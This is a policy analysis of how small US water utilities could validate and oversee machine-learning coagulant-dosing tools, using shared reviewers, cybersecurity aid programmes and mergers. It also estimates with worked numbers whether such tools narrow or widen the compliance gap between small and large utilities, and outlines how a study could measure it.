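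If every utility uses the same tool, the specialist needs to study the vendor's documents only once. If that takes 25 of the 40 hours, the remaining 15 are specific to each plant, and the specialist can serve (1,600 − 25) / 15 = 105 utilities.

But the tool is most likely to fail during storms, and each plant needs its own tests to find out whether it does. If the specialist drives to each plant for all twelve storms in a year, at five hours a trip, the time per utility rises from 40 hours to 100, and one specialist can serve only 16 utilities.

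| How the work is organised | Specialist's hours | Utilities served | Cost per utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tools, no storm visits | 40 each | 40 | $3,000 |
| One tool, no storm visits | 25 once, then 15 each | 105 | $1,140 |
| Different tools, with storm visits | 100 each | 16 | $7,500 |
| One tool, with operators running the storm tests | 25 once, then 20 each | 78 | $1,540 |

The third arrangement costs more than the tool. It is also impossible if the plants are close together, because one storm would muddy all their rivers on the same night. The fourth is much more practical. Operators run a jar test in each storm and send in the results, and the specialist spends an extra five hours a year reviewing them. Each test takes 45 minutes, which adds up to nine hours a year at each plant.

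The work common to all the utilities and the work at each plant also need different skills. A university could examine the model and the vendor's statistics, while a circuit rider who knows the plants could check meters and help operators with jar tests. But academic projects tend to end when their grants do, and the model would need examining for as long as the vendor kept changing it.

The national cost would be modest. If each of the 2,500 or so small utilities on a river or lake bought a dosing tool and needed 40 hours of a specialist's time, the country would need 63 specialists, at a cost of about $7.6 million a year. The NRWA's July grant alone was larger. It might be harder to find 63 people who understand both coagulation and statistics and are willing to make a career of traveling between small towns.

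### When the shared reviewer is wrong

A reviewer who serves forty utilities can give all of them the same bad advice, just as one integrator's weak set-up can expose all its customers. Suppose a tool is unsafe in cold water. If each utility judged it independently and had a 20% chance of missing the fault, eight would accept the tool on average. A specialist reviewing it for all forty might have only a 5% chance of missing the fault, which would lower the average to two. But because every utility would follow the same advice, there would be a 5% chance that all forty accept the tool and a 95% chance that none do.

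The shared reviewer is still the better choice if the forty can limit the damage from that one time in twenty. They could let three plants use the tool for a winter before the others start, and have a second specialist recheck a few approvals each year. Each plant should also keep running jar tests after the tool is approved, because those tests don't depend on the reviewer being right.

### What free cybersecurity help has shown

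The best recent example of sending outside experts into small utilities comes from cybersecurity. In late 2024, the DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and the NRWA started the DEF CON Franklin project. It has sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and is still working with six of them. The volunteers changed default passwords, mapped networks and wrote emergency plans, which almost none of the utilities had.

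Some utilities dropped out because their staff had more urgent work, such as replacing lead pipes. The project also found that most of the "free" services security companies offered were useless to small utilities. One company gave free software licences only to buyers of an expensive device, and another's free monitoring system needed a paid consultant to interpret the data. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, on a separate coaching pilot, also recommends hands-on help because free material isn't enough. A free trial of a dosing tool could fail in the same way if nobody has time to compare its doses with jar tests.

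In August 2026, Franklin began paying for help on a larger scale, with five security companies monitoring the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. When the software detects a possible attack, the company alerts the utility, which can fix the problem or ask for a volunteer. The companies also send what they learn to a new centre run by the NRWA. The first money came from the philanthropist Craig Newmark, but the organiser, Jake Braun, told Cybersecurity Dive that the federal government will eventually have to pay.

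A similar centre could collect recommended doses and jar test results from many plants and notice when the same tool starts to fail in several towns. Someone at each plant would still have to act on the warning. Braun described a utility with two employees and said it had nobody to respond to alerts.

Other programmes offer information or training. WaterISAC (2026) is giving a free year of membership to eligible NRWA members that serve fewer than 10,000 people. USDA and the NRWA have placed cybersecurity circuit riders in Oregon and Vermont for a one-year study, and are training ordinary circuit riders in every state.

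Neighbouring utilities can also teach one another. Chelsie Johnson runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, a city of about 1,500 people. After a Franklin volunteer taught her to set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, she demonstrated it at a regular meeting with her counterparts from nearby cities. At almost no cost, operators on the same river could use similar meetings to compare a tool's doses during the last storm.

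### Advisers who also sell

The people who know most about a tool often have a reason to recommend it. The engineering firm CDM Smith promotes a lead pipe prediction tool from Trinnex, a software company, on its own website. A utility could reasonably question whether such a firm would tell it that it didn't need a model. Likewise, BlueConduit, which sells predictions, helped the nonprofit CNT write the Chicago suburbs' handbook on using them.

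Joint purchasing raises the same problem. In July 2025, NAWC, the association of private water companies, announced that its members would get special access to Trinnex's AI software (NAWC, 2025). A group can negotiate a lower price and better contract terms than a single town can, and one review can serve every member. But NAWC also named Trinnex a "premier partner", which would make it awkward for the association to tell its members that the software doesn't work.

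Neighbouring utilities could avoid this by hiring the reviewer before choosing a vendor and paying the same fee whether or not they buy anything. The reviewer should disclose any payments from vendors and compare the tool with the cheapest alternative, which for a dosing tool is the old rule plus jar tests. MassDEP does not endorse commercial products. It sensibly tells utilities to ask vendors for references from similar systems, but vendors will choose their most satisfied customers.

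### Contract operators, larger owners and mergers

A small utility can also hire a contract operator, which supplies a certified person to run the plant. A contractor may run many plants, like the Arizona contractor with 11 systems. If all 11 used the same dosing tool, validating it would take 25 + 11 × 15 = 190 hours a year, or about 17 hours per plant. However, a tool that allows fewer visits saves the contractor money, while the town bears most of the risk of a bad dose. The town's board should therefore receive the jar test results itself and keep the right to have the tool switched off.

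A bigger step is to sell the utility to a larger company, which pays for repairs and specialists and recovers the cost from customers. Water Online's *Trust In Water Highlights Ways Private, Regulated Water Providers Are Partnering* reports an industry campaign's claim that communities in West Virginia, Missouri and Pennsylvania stabilised failing systems this way, though the campaign presumably chose its best examples. A larger company may also lack experience with these tools, since most of the large utilities in Rapp and colleagues' survey had never used AI.

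Neighbouring publicly owned utilities can merge instead. Suppose a merged utility runs ten plants like the invented one. Validating a tool at 40 hours per plant takes 400 hours a year, a quarter of one specialist's job, which the utility could probably afford. But the daily jar tests and weekly logs still take about 325 hours at each plant, or 3,250 in total, which is two full-time jobs. Merging does little to reduce that work unless some of the plants close. A plant can close, and no longer needs a dosing tool, if a neighbouring plant can supply its town by pipeline.

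Distance limits how many small systems can merge. EPA's *Study on Intractable Public Water Systems Serving Fewer Than 1,000 People* (2022) counts 127,190 public water systems of that size, including places such as campsites and schools with their own wells. Merging even a tenth of them would involve more than 12,000 systems, many far from any neighbour.

In 2002, Scotland combined its three regional water authorities into Scottish Water, a publicly owned national utility that runs treatment works for both cities and remote villages. A village plant can draw on the same engineers as Glasgow's, so one team could examine a dosing tool for the whole country. Staff would still have to test the tool at each works, because the water differs between them.

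Many American towns would object to losing control of their water. After a sale or full merger, the local board no longer sets prices, hires operators or decides whether to use a tool. The new owner might also run several plants from a distant control room and lose the operator who knows the local river. That is a lot to give up for a town whose main problem is judging one dosing tool. A shared reviewer would cost the invented plant $1,140 to $3,000 a year on the figures above, and its board could still refuse the tool.

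## Do these tools narrow or widen the compliance gap between large and small utilities?

Small American utilities break health-based drinking water rules about 1.7 times as often as large ones, and nobody appears to have measured whether machine-learning tools change that ratio. If the tools work equally well everywhere, the gap will probably widen, because large utilities are likely to adopt them first. It could narrow if the tools help small utilities more than large ones, or if states help small utilities get them. Any change may be modest, because many violations have causes that better predictions can't fix.

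### How large the gap is

A utility commits a health-based violation when it exceeds a limit on a contaminant or disinfectant, or fails to treat its water as the rules require. In 2021, about 6.5% of community water systems serving 10,000 people or fewer had at least one such violation, compared with about 4% of larger systems, according to EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024). Other violations, such as missed samples and late reports, made up 90% of all violations and were 1.3 times as common at small systems as at larger ones.

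The health-based gap was slightly larger in an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2022), where small providers averaged roughly twice as many violations as big cities.

The 1.7 ratio probably understates the disadvantage of being small, because most small utilities pump groundwater, which roughly halves the odds of a health-based violation. When EPA compared systems with the same kind of source and owner, those serving 500 people or fewer had nearly three times the odds of those serving 10,001 to 100,000, and systems the size of the invented plant had about 2.3 times the odds. But most small utilities comply. Size, source and ownership together explained only about 2% of the variation in who had a violation, so a utility's small size is a poor predictor of whether it will have one.

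Another common statistic, the share of enforcement priorities that are small systems, is weak evidence of a compliance gap. Regulators score water systems on how serious and long-lasting their violations are, and those with high scores become enforcement priorities. In 2023, 93% of these priorities served 3,300 people or fewer, according to EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America*. The share was 94% in EPA's figures for 2022 and 93% in those for 2019. These figures cover all public water systems, not just community ones, and nearly all public systems are small. More than 87% serve fewer than 1,000 people, according to EPA, and 97% serve 10,000 or fewer, according to US Water Alliance's *Advancing Water Equity in Small and Rural Communities* (2023). The share serving 3,300 or fewer must lie between those two figures, so small systems could make up about 93% of the priorities even if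 size made no difference.

Salzman and Peltzer, in *The Cleanest Water and the Dumbest Kids*, reviewed 25 articles on drinking water violations published between 1997 and 2024. Small size was strongly correlated with monitoring failures, reporting failures and persistent violations, but the evidence linking it to health-based violations was mixed. The articles covered different contaminants, places and periods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

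Newer national figures give totals rather than violation rates by system size. Almost 3,000 community systems had a health-based violation in the 2022 financial year, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement* (Epstein, Nost and colleagues) reports that the number of health-based violations mostly fell from 2006 to 2023, then rose in 2024. Neither source shows whether small utilities have caught up since 2021.

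### Which violations a tool could prevent

The table sorts violations by cause. Its percentages come from EPA's 2021 data, and the percentages for health-based violations are shares of the systems that had such a violation.

| Violation | How common | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sample, late report or missing public notice | 90% of all violations | A reminder, and somebody with time to act on it |
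| Too many disinfection by-products | 65% of surface water systems in violation, 20% of groundwater systems | Better coagulation, a different chlorine dose or fresher water in the pipes |
| Failure to filter or disinfect river or lake water properly | 26% of surface water systems in violation | Better dosing, working alarms, repairs |
| Breach of the rule on germs in groundwater | 31% of groundwater systems in violation | Usually a repair |
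| Arsenic, nitrate, radioactive elements and other chemicals | 36% of groundwater systems in violation | New treatment equipment or another source |

Disinfection by-products are the most promising target. They form when chlorine reacts with natural material such as dissolved plant matter. The operator can't simply cut the chlorine, because too little lets germs survive. Better coagulation removes more of the natural material before the operator adds chlorine, so a good tool for setting the coagulant dose could help. It could also do harm if the vendor designed it only to save coagulant.

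More than half of the community water systems that broke the main by-product rule bought at least some of their water already treated, according to a 2019 analysis reported by EPA. Systems that bought treated water had a violation rate of 4.9%, against 1.4% for other systems. By-products keep forming while water sits in long pipes, so water that meets the limit when it leaves a city's plant can exceed it by the time it reaches a distant village. A coagulant tool would be useless in the village, which has no coagulant pump. The same tool at the city's plant might help, and the village wouldn't have to oversee it, so a large utility's tool could narrow the compliance gap.

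Machine-learning tools could do much less to prevent groundwater violations. In 2019, 83% of the systems that violated the groundwater rule had failed to correct a serious defect that an inspector had found. A village that hasn't replaced a cracked well cap after an inspector told it to, for example, needs a contractor and some money rather than a better forecast. State practice also affects the figures, since six state agencies reported 68% of these violations.

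Arsenic and nitrate problems usually originate in the source water. *Assessing Controls on Drinking Water Quality Violations in Community Water Systems*, by Scanlon, Fakhreddine and colleagues, used a machine-learning model to study the causes of violations. Arsenic and radioactive elements were mainly a problem in the dry Southwest and south-central states, while by-product violations were linked to how utilities ran their systems. The paper also found that small utilities struggle to install and maintain treatment equipment. Machine learning might help with maintenance, for example by predicting when an arsenic filter will wear out, but the utility would still have to buy the filter first.

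Persistent violations at small systems are particularly hard to fix with software. EPA examined 334 systems serving fewer than 1,000 people that had health-based violations for most of each year from 2016 to 2018. Arsenic, nitrate and other inorganic chemicals accounted for half of their 4,150 violations, and disinfection by-products for about a third. EPA says that operational changes can resolve many by-product violations but that resolving arsenic and nitrate violations requires major investment.

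These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a coagulant tool could reduce violations. About 33% of the community systems with health-based violations use surface water. If half of the by-product violators among them buy treated water, about 19% of all systems in violation treat their own surface water and have a problem that better dosing might affect. If every eligible plant used a tool that prevented half of those violations, the number of systems in violation would fall by about 10%. This estimate is probably too high, because some filtration failures come from broken equipment.

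### When a reminder would do

Missed samples and late reports are much more common. The rules set the dates in advance, so a calendar could prevent many of them without any prediction.

According to EPA, a community system must take from about 50 to more than 1,000 samples a year, depending on its size and water source. Missing one is enough for a violation. Suppose a hypothetical plant has to take 120 samples a year and its operators have a 1% chance of forgetting each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. If a reminder halves the chance of forgetting each sample, the chance of a violation falls to about 45%. For it to fall to 10%, the operators would have to forget only about one sample in 1,100.

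Large utilities have more samples to miss, yet fewer of them have violations that aren't health-based. About 33% of systems serving 500 people or fewer had such a violation, compared with 16.5% of systems serving more than 100,000. If the smallest systems take 50 samples a year and the largest take 1,000, and each miss is independent, the smallest miss about one sample in 124 and the largest about one in 5,500. These assumptions are crude, and the violations include overdue paperwork as well as missed samples, but the difference in reliability is probably much larger than the violation rates suggest. Large utilities presumably achieve their reliability with schedules and spare staff rather than machine learning.

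Missed monitoring is also common in state records. In 2025, Mississippi recorded 89 monitoring violations of its main rule on bacteria at 68 systems, but only 20 violations of the by-product limits at 13 systems, according to the Mississippi State Department of Health's *Mississippi Public Water Systems Compliance Report 2025*.

Generative AI could help utilities catch up on overdue paperwork. About a third of the non-health violations in EPA's 2021 count dated from earlier years, and many involved annual water quality reports or public notices that utilities still hadn't issued. A chatbot could draft an overdue annual report in minutes, but an operator could also fill in the year's results on a template in minutes, with less risk of including a made-up number. The chatbot has a clearer advantage when the results are scattered across laboratory letters and handwritten logs, as long as an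 operator checks the numbers it extracts.

Calendars and chatbots can't collect water samples. EPA identified 1,547 systems serving fewer than 1,000 people that had monitoring, reporting or notification violations for most of each year from 2016 to 2018. Together they had 47,732 such violations, or about ten per system per year. An owner who misses that many deadlines has probably received plenty of reminders already, and a visiting specialist or a shared operator would be more useful than another reminder.

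### The case for narrowing

People who expect AI to help small utilities catch up mostly argue that it offers scarce expertise at a low price. Bonawandt says generative AI can help small utilities address shortages of staff and resources, and can be less costly and technical than they fear. Gigi Karmous-Edwards, whose firm leads the technical work on the Water Research Foundation's generative AI project, hopes it will "bridge the digital divide", according to Qatium. Pham calls AI a promising way for small systems to work more efficiently, but warns of challenges. The US Water Alliance, a nonprofit, promotes digital tools to help small and rural communities.

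Water Online's *How AI Is Democratizing Utility Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a utility no longer needs a data analyst to find out which district used the most water last night, because staff can ask in plain English instead of writing database queries. However, the article is about utilities that have already invested heavily in digital meters and sensors, and a village that reads its meters by hand has little data to ask about.

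The most persuasive version of this argument is that a small utility may gain more from the same tool than a large one, whether or not small utilities adopt more tools. A city with a staff chemist may gain little from software that recommends the dose the chemist would have chosen, while a new operator working alone might gain a great deal. EPA's study of persistent violators offers some indirect support. Among systems that broke the by-product rules, the most common obstacle was being "unable to address treatment challenges", which expert advice could help with.

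The same study found that 40% of the community systems with persistent health-based violations had no up-to-date plan for operating and maintaining their equipment. A chatbot could help an operator write one in an afternoon, but it is much less certain that the plan would improve the water. EPA reviewed state policies that encourage or require plans for managing pipes and equipment, and concluded that the policies hadn't been in place long enough to have a measurable effect.

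Tools might also help a utility through a vacancy. If one of the invented plant's two operators leaves, the other can still get a recommended dose on a morning when the river is muddy. But the vacancy that makes the tool more necessary also leaves less time to check it. The daily jar test and weekly log, which took 8% of two operators' time, now take about 16% of the remaining operator's time.

These sources offer a plausible mechanism, but none reports violation rates before and after a utility adopted a tool. Some come from people who sell AI products or work on AI projects.

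### The case for widening

The argument that these tools will widen the gap is that large utilities will adopt them first. About a quarter of the large utilities surveyed in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* had tried AI, and most of the others said they would or might use it within five years. Small utilities are probably further behind, at least with tools that need sensors and years of digital records.

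The US Water Alliance describes a "widening knowledge gap" between large urban utilities and small communities, and says that large utilities get more of the sector's attention and funding. It was writing about the sector in general, not machine learning, but a similar gap could develop with AI if small utilities hear about useful tools later and have less money to try them.

Large utilities also have better data. If a vendor trains its model mostly on readings from large customers, the tool may work less well for a small plant that draws from an unusual river.

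The difference in oversight could widen the gap even if every utility bought the same tool. As an invented example, suppose a tool would prevent 30 of every 100 violations, but its mistakes would cause 20 new ones if nobody caught them. A city that catches 90% of the mistakes misses two, so its violations fall by 28%. A small town that catches half misses ten, so its violations fall by only 20%. If the tool's mistakes would cause 60 new violations instead of 20, the city's violations would still fall by 24%, but the town's would not fall at all.

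According to a July guest column in Water Online (2026), a utility with little money may lack a backup or enough staff to step in quickly when a pump fails, and the result can be a water quality violation. A utility that short of staff will also have trouble responding when a machine-learning tool fails.

### How adoption changes the ratio

A simple formula combines the two arguments. Adoption is the share of utilities using a tool, and the effect is the share of violations that it prevents at those utilities:

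new ratio = old ratio × (1 − small adoption × small effect) / (1 − large adoption × large effect)

Suppose a tool prevents 30% of health-based violations wherever a utility uses it, and that 10% of small utilities and 60% of large ones adopt it. Violations then fall by 3% among small utilities and by 18% among large ones. The share of small utilities in violation falls from 6.5% to 6.3%, and the share of large ones from 3.8% to 3.1%. Both groups improve on average, but the gap widens, because small utilities go from being 1.7 times as likely as large ones to be in violation to about 2.0 times as likely.

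The gap narrows only if adoption multiplied by effect is greater for small utilities than for large ones. The table shows this calculation for several invented cases, each starting from a ratio of 1.7.

| Case | Small utilities: adoption, effect | Large utilities: adoption, effect | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large utilities adopt first | 10%, 30% | 60%, 30% | 2.0 |
| Both adopt equally, and the tool works equally well | 60%, 30% | 60%, 30% | 1.7 |
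| Both adopt equally, but small ones catch fewer mistakes | 60%, 20% | 60%, 28% | 1.8 |
| Large utilities adopt more but gain little | 30%, 30% | 60%, 10% | 1.6 |
| States supply the tool to small utilities | 60%, 30% | 10%, 30% | 1.4 |
| The tool causes extra violations at small utilities | 30%, −10% | 60%, 30% | 2.1 |

If states supply the tool, the percentages in the opening example are reversed, so small utilities' violations fall by 18% and large utilities' by 3%. The ratio could also fall without a public programme, because large utilities may have too few preventable mistakes left for the tool to make much difference. But if 10% of small utilities and 60% of large ones adopt the tool, it would have to be more than six times as effective at the small ones for the ratio to fall.

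An effect of 30% is probably too high for a dosing tool, since even preventing half of the relevant violations would reduce the total by only about 10%. With a 10% effect and the same unequal adoption, the ratio rises from 1.7 to about 1.8. *Water Works* (Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) found that federally subsidised loans to water systems cut the share of readings above health standards by nearly 10%. Where a loan targeted a particular pollutant, the share for that pollutant fell by 36%. Those loans can pay for wells, pipes and treatment plants, so it would be surprising if a software subscription had three times the effect of the average loan.

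The formula also assumes that the utilities adopting a tool start with an average number of violations. The first small utilities to adopt may well be the best run, with a manager who has time to talk to vendors. If the 10% that adopt account for 5% of small utilities' violations, a tool that prevents 30% of the adopters' violations lowers the group's total by 1.5%. A state could do better by offering the tool to utilities with by-product problems that better dosing might solve. If those utilities made up 10% of small utilities but accounted for 30% of the violations, the same tool would lower the total by 9%.

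A higher ratio isn't a good reason to keep useful tools away from large utilities. In the opening example, the tool would keep about 86 small utilities and 33 large ones out of violation, even though the ratio would rise to 2.0. Large utilities serve most of the population. In 2021, EPA counted 3,066 community systems with health-based violations, 94% of them small. The people with reason to complain are those in small towns whose utilities could have used the tool safely but never got it.

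Closing the gap entirely would take much more. Small utilities would have to cut their health-based violations by 41% while large utilities' violations stayed the same. For other violations, where the ratio is 1.3, a 23% cut would be enough. That would happen if half of small utilities prevented 46% of their missed samples and late paperwork, which seems achievable with better scheduling and a little extra help.

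### What a compliance study would need

No published study appears to compare compliance before and after utilities adopted a machine-learning tool. Such a comparison would be weak evidence of a tool's effect, because violations also rise and fall for other reasons. Iowa recorded 38 violations of the nitrate limit in 2023 and 14 in 2024, according to Iowa Public Radio (2026), and the number rose sharply again in 2025. A vendor that had installed a tool across the state at the end of 2023 could have claimed credit for a 63% drop in the first year.

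A better study would compare the change at utilities that adopted the tool with the change at similar utilities that hadn't yet adopted it, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of by-product readings above the limit falls from 8% to 5% at the adopters and, over the same period, from 8% to 6% at utilities that adopt two years later. The first drop is three percentage points and the second is two, so the estimated effect of the tool is one point. Later adopters make a better comparison than utilities that never adopt, because they are more likely to have similar managers and budgets. Keiser and colleagues used this approach to compare water systems that received loans early with those that received them late.

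The number of violations is a poor measure of whether these tools narrow the compliance gap. A system counts as in violation if it had an unresolved violation on even one day in the past year, so a tool that shortened a violation from 300 days to 30 would appear to have had no effect. Utilities can also avoid some violations by changing how often they test. A model that predicts disinfection by-products could even help a utility take its sample on a day when levels are low, which would improve its compliance record but not its water quality.

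Better monitoring can widen the recorded compliance gap between small and large utilities. Suppose 65 of every 1,000 small utilities have a recorded health-based violation, and another 200 have none on record but have missed required samples. If a reminder system gets those 200 to test, and 5% of them find a contaminant above its limit, the number with a recorded violation rises from 65 to 75. The ratio of the small utilities' violation rate to the large utilities' rate then rises from 1.7 to about 2.0, although the water is no worse and customers know more about it.

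Keiser and colleagues avoided several of these problems by collecting 266 million readings from 48 states instead of relying on reported violations. A study of dosing tools could likewise use readings of filtered-water turbidity and by-products. It should also record how long each violation lasted and how many of the required samples each utility took.

Sample size is another reason to use readings rather than violations. About 8.7% of surface water systems had a health-based violation in 2021. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, a simple comparison of violation rates would need about 1,570 utilities in each group, or 3,140 in total. The United States has only about 2,500 small utilities that draw directly on a river or lake. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 15,700 in each group. Following the same utilities for several years would help, but not enough if only a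 few hundred had adopted the tool.

Researchers would also have to find out which utilities use which tools and when they started. No national list exists, and a utility may not know that its equipment contains a model. State inspectors could ask utilities, and vendors have customer lists with dates. The study should record whether the tool only gives advice, how often operators follow it and whether they still run jar tests. Without those details, researchers couldn't tell whether a poor result came from a bad tool or from operators not using it.

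A utility often adopts a tool around the same time as another change, such as a new filter, a new operator or a state crackdown, which could also explain an improvement. One way to check is to look at a contaminant that the tool shouldn't affect. If a coagulant tool appears to reduce nitrate as much as by-products, something else is probably responsible. Keiser and colleagues used a similar check when they tested whether drinking water loans appeared to affect pollution in the air, rivers and lakes.

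A state that was going to pay for the tools could learn more about their effect by assigning them at random. Suppose it has 120 small surface water plants and can supply 40 of them in the first year. It could randomly assign 40 plants to get the dosing tool, 40 to get a sampling calendar and a monthly call from a specialist, and 40 to carry on as before until the following year. The calendar and calls would help show whether any benefit comes from the tool itself or from the extra attention that comes with it. With only 40 plants in each group, the state would learn little from counting violations, but it could compare thousands of turbidity readings, including those from every storm.

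Even a well-run trial at small plants would not by itself show whether these tools narrow or widen the gap. Researchers would also need to know how many large utilities use the same kind of tool and how much it helps them. A vendor with customers of both sizes could supply much of that data, ideally to researchers it doesn't pay.
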